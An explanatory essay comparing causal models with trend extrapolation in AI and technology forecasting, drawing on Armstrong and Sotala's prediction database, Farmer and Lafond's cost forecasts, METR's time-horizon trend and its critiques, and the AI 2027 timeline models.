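# Causal models versus trend extrapolation in forecasting AI and technology

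## How Armstrong and Sotala separated causal models from trends

A causal model forecasts a technology's progress from stated drivers, so forecasters can work out how the forecast would change if one of those drivers changed. Trend extrapolation extends a past curve without explaining why it rose. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use both methods but disagree about which deserves more trust, especially for predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

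In an invented example, a factory made 1,000 tonnes in year one, 1,100 in year two and 1,210 in year three. Output grew by 10 per cent each year, so a forecaster who continues the trend expects 1,331 tonnes in year four. Another forecaster looks at the number of machines and the yield of each. The factory began with ten machines that yielded 100 tonnes each. Better maintenance raised the yield to 110 tonnes in year two, and the owner bought an eleventh machine in year three. For year four the owner plans no purchase but expects each machine to yield 121 tonnes, so the second forecaster also expects 1,331 tonnes (11 × 121).

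On the first day of year four, a machine breaks and nobody can repair it. The forecaster who counts machines now has ten, each producing 121 tonnes, and cuts the forecast to 1,210 tonnes. The forecaster who extrapolates the curve still predicts 1,331 tonnes, because the past data have not changed, and will lower the forecast only after a bad year enters the data.

In general form, a steady exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

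log h(t) = a + bt

Here h is the quantity of interest, t is time, a sets the starting level and b is the growth rate. For the factory, in natural logarithms, b is about 0.095, which gives a doubling time of a little over seven years. The causal forecast has the form

h = f(drivers)

and in the factory f is simply machines multiplied by yield. The two forms are closer than they look. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if the number of machines and the yield each grow at a constant rate, output follows a straight line whose slope b is the sum of those two rates. Someone who extrapolates that line is betting that the drivers will go on growing as before, without knowing what they are.

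Causal forecasting is also difficult, because the forecaster must forecast the drivers themselves. If the owner arrived at 121 tonnes by assuming that yield would rise by 10 per cent because it did last time, the causal model contains a trend extrapolation. The model still shows the forecaster where to look for the error when a forecast fails.

### Six ways to predict AI

Armstrong and Sotala applied this distinction to published predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They sorted the methods behind the predictions into six loose groups: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert authority and non-expert authority.

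Armstrong and Sotala use physics as their example of a causal model. A physicist calculates a system's final state from its momentum, energy and charge, and different starting values would give a different result. Outside the hard sciences, people seldom understand the causes that well. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that trend extrapolations, which they called non-causal models, can still have some success there. Their example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, which the engineer Gordon Moore described in 1965.

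The outside view predicts a case from the record of a class to which the forecaster assigns it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Transistor counts, hard-drive sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar have all followed exponential curves, so if AI belongs in the same class, it should follow one too. The prediction depends on whether AI does belong there. Armstrong and his coauthors observed that people often take the outside view without saying so, and seldom justify the grouping beyond a general appeal to similarity. They added that in some domains there is evidence that the method improves accuracy.

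The other groups include philosophical arguments, such as supposed proofs that AI is impossible, and predictions from authority. To accept a prediction from authority, the reader has to trust the predictor's judgement where the stated reasons are not enough.

Actual predictions often mix these methods. Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" takes the outside view by grouping biological evolution, technology and computing into one class, then offers a causal explanation of why all of them speed up. Moore's law is a key input. In Armstrong and Sotala's reading, the main evidence that Kurzweil's law is accurate is his own expertise.

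### What the database can and cannot settle

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at MIRI (then the Singularity Institute), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Where a predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint. Where someone named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median member's prediction. If a predictor spoke only of partial AI or of superintelligent AI, he used the date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the writer meant a range or an end date. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the same records by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100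 years" could end up fifty years apart under Armstrong's rules.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The one regularity was that many predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 classed as expert in the 2012 paper and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had placed AI about as far ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from non-expert ones, or either from past failures.

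Part of that conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had a column for predictions that rested on expert authority, with 62 entries, but no column for expertise. Between coding and analysis, the column was mistaken for a list of experts. An AI researcher who gave a reasoned argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were counted as both experts and non-experts.

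Predictions do differ by the predictor's occupation. AI Impacts cut the data to 65 predictions, partly by removing duplicates. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 researchers who worked on AGI and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, though both groups are small. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the case against expert timelines still holds, because experts contradict one another, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists find that expertise develops poorly where people get little feedback on their guesses. That seems right, though the evidence that the predictions resemble past failed ones comes from only fifteen cases.

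The database contains little evidence on whether causal models forecast better than trends, because most forecasters used neither. The 2012 paper describes AI timelines as "almost wholly grounded on expert judgment". The 33 predictions without the expert-authority label include causal models, trends, outside views, philosophical arguments, non-expert opinion, restatements of other people's forecasts and entries too unclear to classify. Nobody compared the accuracy of the few causal models with that of the few trends, so the data do not show that causal models did better. A proper comparison was not possible in 2012, since a prediction for 2040, for example, could not yet be checked.

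The 2014 paper concludes that predictions from models are better than predictions from intuition alone. Its support comes partly from other fields, where a simple formula often outperforms the experts who supplied its criteria, and partly from Kurzweil's record. Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. Of the grades, 42 per cent were true or weakly true, which the researchers thought impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil himself counted 127 out of 147 as correct, so they advised readers to trust his model over his personal judgement. His model was the continuing exponential growth of computing, so this evidence, if anything, favours a trend.

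### Grind and insight

Many of the timelines in the database belong to a type that Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster picks a level of computing power, often an estimate of how many operations the human brain performs per second, and uses Moore's law to predict the year in which computers will reach it. Such a forecast can look like an extrapolation, but it depends on the forecaster's key assumption that this much computing power is enough for AI, which is a matter of judgement.

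The paper separates grind from insight to describe what such arguments leave out. Grind is progress by accumulated work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Managers can estimate the length of projects they are not directly involved in, and even video games, which need plenty of creative work, usually come out close to the announced date. Moore's law may be the purest case, since the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight is progress that needs unexpected new ideas. The paper's examples are open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when these will be solved. Its main example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved in November 2026 by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous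 problem*, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it.

In one respect, the arrival of AI looked harder to predict than the proof of a theorem. Mathematicians could write down the statement they wanted to prove, but nobody knew which ideas AI still lacked, or whether it lacked any.

"Moore's law hence AI" assumes that grind alone will lead to AI. The argument works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. They made an exception for whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, because they thought its advocates had made a convincing case that effort would be enough. Their objection shows that the other forecasters had not ruled out the need for new ideas, not that AI requires them. It also applies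 to a causal model whose only driver is computing power, though the omission is easier to spot once someone has listed the drivers.

### The counterfactual resiliency test

A critic can examine a causal model's assumptions one at a time, but a trend extrapolation has little to examine beyond the assumption that the pattern will continue, and arguments about it tend to end with one person finding it plausible and another not. Armstrong and Sotala proposed checking such extrapolations with a counterfactual resiliency test, which Armstrong developed at length in an online post.

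The test involves a model M, which turns past trends T into a prediction P, and the actual outcome O. If P is a good guide to O, the two should change together when history runs a little differently. The tester looks for histories in which they don't, and may alter anything that the model ignores. Either the trends change, and with them the prediction, while the outcome stays the same, or the outcome changes while the trends and the prediction stay the same. The broken machine in the factory is an example of the second case, because output falls but the past record and its extrapolation stay the same.

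Armstrong tried this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats human history as a series of jumps in growth, from larger brains to hunting, farming and industry. Hanson uses the intervals between the jumps and the growth rate after each to predict another jump about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution. The economy would then double every week or two, probably because people had learned to copy minds as software.

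Armstrong judged that Hanson's model fails in both directions. Its inputs, the dates of earlier jumps, could easily have been different. A worse climate could have kept people hunting for far longer, and more species fit for domestication could have brought farming forward. Ancient Greece, which had mathematicians and simple steam engines, might have begun to industrialise. Each change would give Hanson's method a different date for the next jump, yet none obviously affects how hard it is to build an AI or copy a brain. The outcome could also change while the earlier dates stayed the same. Armstrong suggested that if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and slice, and engineers might have copied one by the 1970s.

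Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, does no better on this test, because asteroid impacts or a deadlier plague could have shifted its timeline by centuries or millions of years. Armstrong and colleagues class the law as a causal model because Kurzweil means it to explain the acceleration, so a model that states a cause can still fail the test. The law held up much better when they reduced it to an extrapolation of recent progress in computing.

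Moore's law was the one that did not clearly fail in any of the histories Armstrong imagined. He considered Intel going bankrupt early, silicon being scarce, and nobody discovering photolithography, the technique that prints circuits onto chips. The test also revealed two unstated conditions for the law, a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The 2014 paper notes that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

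The most serious objection from readers of the post was that nobody can judge whether an altered history is plausible without some idea of what causes what. A tester with a good causal model could forecast with that instead, and people turn to trends precisely when they have no such model. Another objection was that Armstrong had tested Moore's law too leniently, since an asteroid in 1985 would have stopped it too. One reader thought the number of trials explained the whole result, because Hanson has about four transitions to work with, while Moore's law has had some 25 doublings.

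Armstrong answered the charge that he had been too gentle with Moore's law by arguing that a model's scope determines which disasters are fair tests of it. Kurzweil's law is supposed to hold across a natural history full of meteor impacts, so a few more should not disrupt it. Moore's law covers a few decades of one industry, so a fair test is an economic or political shock. It had continued through real recessions. Armstrong conceded that a worldwide communist takeover might end it, in which case the law needs the qualifier "in a market economy".

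This answers the complaint about asteroids but not the one about causal knowledge, as Armstrong had already partly conceded. He called the test informal and subjective, and its stated purpose is to find out where people disagree rather than to rule models out. A trend can also pass the test because its causes are obscure. It is hard to imagine what would break Moore's law partly because nobody agrees on why it works, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. The test also doesn't show when a resilient trend will reach a physical limit.

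### The same division in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey that language models largely drafted for researchers at the RAND Corporation, sorts the main quantitative methods into four categories: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, compute-centric models, and empirical trend extrapolation. Forecasters still use expert opinion, but now with questionnaires and scoring rules. Trend extrapolation is its own category and includes new trends, such as the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time.

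Compute-centric models, which estimate when enough computing power for AGI will be available, come closest to the causal models Armstrong and Sotala described in 2012. Sarma and colleagues credit them with making forecasters state assumptions that others can dispute, but warn that modest changes to some of those assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Forecasters largely use trends to estimate the future values of the models' drivers, such as processing power and hardware spending.

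## The case for extrapolating trends

People who extrapolate trends usually accept that trends have causes. They argue that forecasters rarely know all the causes or how strongly each one acts, and that wrong guesses about causes can make a forecast worse. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, make this argument about the cost of technologies. Each technology's own history explains why its cost rose or fell in a particular year, but they found that long-run trends were usually steady enough to forecast without knowing that history.

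A trend can be steady because it is the sum of many separate efforts. Suppose that 100 teams each have an even chance of making a small improvement in a given year. About 50 will succeed, and a year with fewer than 40 or more than 60 successes will be rare, even though nobody can say in advance which teams will succeed. The total is this predictable only if the teams succeed or fail independently. A new idea that all of them adopt at once can shift the trend.

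An exponential trend also has only two numbers to fit, so the forecaster has little room to adjust it towards a preferred answer. Forecasters can measure its errors by fitting it to the early years of a historical record and comparing the forecast with the later years. Many technologies have decades of cost data, which is enough for this test.

### The record in other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, among them chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. For each technology they had between 10 and 39 years of data on the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. The two formulas that forecast best were general versions of Moore's law and Wright's law:

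Moore's law: log(cost) = a − m × time

Wright's law: log(cost) = b − w × log(total units produced so far)

Theodore Wright proposed what is now called Wright's law in 1936 to describe the cost of aeroplanes. Under this law, each doubling of total production lowers the cost by the same percentage, supposedly because manufacturers learn by doing. This makes it a simple causal model in which production drives cost.

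Nagy and his coauthors compared the formulas by hindcasting. They chose a past year, fitted each formula only to earlier data, forecast the cost in later years and measured the errors. They repeated this for other starting years and for every technology.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 per cent for each year of the forecast. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Adding parameters did not improve the forecasts. A formula that combined time with total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Another, which used both annual and total production, did worse than simpler formulas in long-range forecasts.

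Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows at a rate g, then log(total production) rises by g each year, and under Wright's law log(cost) falls by w × g each year. This is Moore's law with m = w × g. The two laws would give different forecasts only if production departed from its exponential trend. With w = 0.5 and g = 0.2, both have log(cost) falling by 0.1 a year. If g then doubled, the yearly fall would become 0.2 under Wright's law and remain 0.1 under Moore's. The database had too few such cases to tell the two laws apart.

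These results therefore support trends over causal models only while the driver itself follows a trend. Wright's law also requires a figure for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, found the same near-tie with a different statistical model. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one law was far off, the other usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

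Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how much confidence a forecaster should place in an extrapolation. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, each year's value is last year's value plus an average change, μ, and a random shock, n. Shocks are permanent, so forecasters start from the latest observation rather than from a line fitted to all the past ones. To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the average yearly change over the last m years. In most of the tests m was 5, so each forecast used only six years of data.

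From a collection of 66 technologies, the researchers kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Hindcasting gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. If the yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's own yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year ahead. With m = 5, the formula gives 20 for a five-year forecast and 200 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error, which is the square root, roughly triples. With 16 years of past data instead of five, the typical error at twenty years is about half as large.

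The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good years tended to follow good years, while the formula assumes that shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this and chose its value to match the observed errors, which gave a good fit at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and the method gave a probability of about 5 per cent that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

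The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose costs rose. There were also signs that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts of more than 11 years, though few technologies had records long enough to check. They offered their method as a benchmark for other forecasts, and expected that theories of why technologies improve at different rates would eventually beat it.

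### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR begins by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks, from small pieces of office work to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. Each AI model then attempts every task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress. METR next fits a success curve for each model:

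p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a model with a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, the chance is 80 per cent on a 15-minute task and 20 per cent on a four-hour task. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which for this model would be 15 minutes.

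The last step is to regress log h on release date for the models that were the most capable when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, and METR's researchers noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

That trend, a doubling every seven months, is steeper than any in Farmer and Lafond's data. It amounts to growth of about 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of their 53 technologies, fell by 0.84 a year. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies fluctuated more, which is a reason to expect large errors in an AI forecast, to the extent that results about costs apply to capabilities at all.

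The measured rate depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, partly because the oldest models kept their old estimates, but the doubling time for recent models became shorter.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
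| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

By late 2026 there was enough new data to check the original trend. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to 7.2 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 32 hours. METR's report for that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

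Growth was still roughly exponential, but the rate fitted to 2019–2025 was too slow, so the forecast was nearly four times too low. That ratio is approximate because the 27 hours come from a new and harder set of tasks. METR's own figures also show the mismatch between the sets, since doubling every 3.6 months for 20 months would have turned one hour into 47 rather than 27.

A forecaster who fitted only the models since 2024 would have come much closer. The line has just two parameters, but the forecaster also chooses where it starts, and in 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster rate was more than noise. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. Cotra (2026) reported in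 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, and that the forecast looked much too low. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. An error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every point on the logarithmic chart moves by the same distance, so the slope stays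 the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

### Whether the curve will bend

Critics of exponential forecasts point out that growth of this kind always stops somewhere. Many technologies follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and its early part is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models:

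h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

In this formula, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where h is half of γ, and flattens after that. Ge and his coauthors put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

They also fitted a statistical model that separates a language model's base ability from the extra ability it gains when developers train it to reason through a problem before answering. The two abilities multiply, and each can follow its own curve. With logistic curves, the fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The researchers proved that a product of staggered logistic curves can look exponential until the last one flattens, so continued exponential growth would need a series of new breakthroughs.

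| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.4 |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.7 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.8 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.7 |

The single logistic curve has by far the smallest error, but the comparison favours it. Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to the horizons themselves, so the few most recent models, which have the longest horizons, have the most influence on the fit. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10 per cent error counts equally for an old model and a new one. All the errors in the table were also measured on the data used to fit the curves, so they don't test forecasting. Ge and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that they wanted to "highlight the fragility of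 existing forecasts", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Even so, the logistic curve has a ceiling that can be tested against later models. In METR's original data, the leading models released on either side of the inflection were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109. The curve's typical error was only about five minutes, so its value at the inflection must have been near 100 minutes. The ceiling is twice that, or a little over three hours.

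METR had already measured a longer horizon than that. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the original tasks, though its interval included 200. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, and no plausible difference between task sets explains a gap that large.

The two-part model did little better. Its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026 and then fell below it, while the measured horizons were well above both. Ge and his coauthors were right that the existing data could not determine the shape of the curve. But the exponential forecast was too low, and they had warned that it would be too high. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit the data, and nobody can estimate that ceiling until growth starts to slow.

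A backtest on a wider range of abilities gave a similar result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It does this by finding the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best reproduce the scores. A straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

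They had picked the date because it was about the worst possible one for the trend, just as developers were introducing reasoning models. The small error is therefore encouraging for extrapolation, though this is one test over one year. When they estimated a breakpoint from the data instead, it fell in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The same method found accelerations that did not exist in 38 per cent of simulated histories, so this result is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up in several other measures too, but warned that it might be limited to programming and mathematics.

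### The choice of scale

The shape of a curve depends on the units of its vertical axis. A dollar is the same unit at any price, although Farmer and Lafond still had trouble with the costs of products such as televisions, which improved in quality as their prices changed. AI capability has no such unit. A benchmark score may show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If scores only rank models, any rescaling that keeps their order is equally valid, and rescaling can turn an exponential into a straight line or put a bend in it.

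On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, AI progress is roughly a straight line, rising by 0.55 units a year. The researchers conceded that it is unclear what a score of 3 means, so they matched the scores to METR's results to give the units some meaning. They found that the time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so the same progress is linear on their scale and exponential when measured by time horizon.

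Time horizons are easier to interpret because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. But multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. It rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

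Leading models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025. The scale may therefore account for part of the apparent speed-up in those years. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, which began from a horizon of about an hour, where Fithian found that difficulty rises almost evenly again.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting an event that can be checked without choosing a scale, such as the first time a model completes half of a fixed set of week-long tasks. But the date they predict still depends on the scale they use to extend the trend. A line fitted to shorter tasks gives the right date only if longer tasks get harder at the same rate.

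## The case for modelling causes

An extrapolated trend holds only while its causes continue as before, so people who model causes want that assumption stated. The curve alone can't show when the assumption will fail. Suppose governments capped the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train AI models. A line through past capabilities has no term for compute, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the cap would halve the rate of progress or barely change it. The line also can't show whether better AI is helping researchers build still better AI. That feedback may speed up growth, but the early part of the resulting curve can look like an ordinary exponential.

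### Gears-level models

Users of the forum LessWrong call a causal model "gears-level" if its parts constrain one another, so that changing one part has definite consequences for the rest. The name comes from an example in Valentine's *Gears in Understanding* (2017). A closed box has a gear showing on each side. Someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, and an observer who can't see inside doesn't know which way the right one will turn. If a friend looks in and reports "clockwise", the observer has only the friend's word for it. With the box open, the observer can see how the gears mesh, work out the answer, and tell if the friend was wrong, however many other people agree with him.

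Valentine's three tests of a model are how much a person could infer from finding it false, how hard it is to imagine that it is right but one variable is different, and whether someone who forgot a variable could work it out from the others. The factory model passes the third test, because anyone who knows that eleven machines made 1,210 tonnes can work out the yield of 110 tonnes per machine. A fitted trend does badly on the second, because its growth rate could just as well have been 5 per cent as 10, and nothing else the forecaster believes would have to change.

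*Gears vs Behavior* (Wentworth, 2019) defines a gears-level model as one that makes predictions about a system's insides that people can check separately from its outward behaviour. A statistical model fitted to a gearbox's inputs and outputs may predict them perfectly, yet it can't distinguish two gearboxes that behave alike but have different parts. Wentworth thinks a model either has gears or lacks them, while Valentine describes a spectrum. The spectrum suits AI forecasts better, since most model some parts causally and fit others to data. Valentine also warns that having gears doesn't make a model accurate.

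In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute tries to explain METR's time horizons by treating a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In the simplest version, an AI model with a 98 per cent chance of success at each step completes a 34-step task half the time and an 11-step task 80 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles both lengths, to 69 and 22 steps. This would explain why METR's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons had grown at the same rate. A fuller version also accounted for similarities between the AI models' results, but not for similarities between tasks. The approach doesn't explain why failure rates fall, which a forecaster would need to know to predict when they will stop falling.

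### Reinforcement learning and the expected slowdown

An early 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, argued that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024, doubling about every 3.5 months, because of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever earned a good score. Developers had used little compute on RL for reasoning and coding, so they could increase the amount very quickly.

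That can't last, because RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of it. Suppose RL takes 10 per cent of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 25 per cent after one year and 62.5 per cent after two. A third year at that pace would need 156 per cent of the budget. From then on, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute. The post therefore forecast that progress would start to slow in 2026 and return to the old seven-month doublings in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project research group, had given the same explanation in December 2025 and also thought a slowdown was more likely than not.

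The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown. A rougher check is less decisive. The longest horizon rose from about five hours in late November 2025 to 27 hours a year later, doubling about every five months. Seven-month doublings would have given about 16 hours. A five-month pace could fit a slowdown that had only begun, but this check is less reliable than METR's own fit because the task set changed. The 2027 part of the forecast is still unresolved.

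The explanation could still be right about 2024 and 2025, because RL may have caused the speed-up then and something else may have sustained it afterwards. The post suggested one possibility, which is that AI might become useful enough to accelerate AI research. Its guess was that doubling the speed of a company's research and development would take time horizons of around six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours. If METR's later assessment of Anthropic is right, overall progress doubled while the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours.

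Growing use of RL and growing help from AI could each produce a 3.5-month doubling time for a while, but the first implies a slowdown and the second may imply further acceleration. As in Wentworth's gearbox problem, forecasters could not tell from the curve up to early 2026 which was at work. Developers disclose few details of how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't easily check whether RL has reached its limit.

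### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with models meant to show that the date was plausible. One of these models extended METR's 80 per cent time horizon, then about 15 minutes, to the level required for a "superhuman coder", a system that could do the work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One forecaster put the required horizon at six weeks and another, Eli Lifland, at ten years.

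A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code. The main target of titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, was a curve that received over 40 per cent of the forecasters' weight. On this "superexponential" curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Even an endless series of doublings then takes a finite time:

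4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10 per cent figure strongly affected the result, yet the forecasters gave no uncertainty range or justification for it.

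They did offer arguments for the general shape. They suggested that moving from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as moving from hour-long to week-long ones, because the longer tasks need few extra skills. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with experience, and there is less material for a model to learn from. They also argued that METR's trend had recently sped up, but a single step to a faster exponential would also explain that.

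The AI 2027 forecasters replied that they should have given the superexponential curve more weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, and no exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If such an AI is possible, the curve must therefore steepen at some point, but the steepening need not have begun by 2025, and 10 per cent may not be the right rate. The forecasters chose the shape on theoretical grounds rather than deriving it from compute or research effort, so the most influential part of their model was closer to trend extrapolation than to causal modelling.

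The forecasters accepted some of the criticism. titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, each received $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug in how the code handled AI speeding up research. Fixing the problems they raised and a few smaller ones moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The forecasters argued that the alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone. Critics could at least find and correct these errors, which is much harder to do with a guessed date.

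### The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model

The group's replacement model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), centres on the feedback between AI and research. It starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. More effective compute yields more capable AI, which writes code faster, so researchers can run experiments sooner. More capable AI also has better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Coding, research taste and the compute available for experiments determine how fast algorithms improve, though each improvement takes more effort than the last. Better algorithms then raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

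Some of the inputs are much better grounded than others:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present time horizons | METR's measurements |
| Future compute and research staff | Extrapolation, with growth expected to slow |
| How time horizons rise with effective compute | METR's trend, usually with an added upward curve |
| Horizon at which AI automates all coding | Guess |
| How quickly research taste improves | Analogy with AI's past progress through the human range on other measures |
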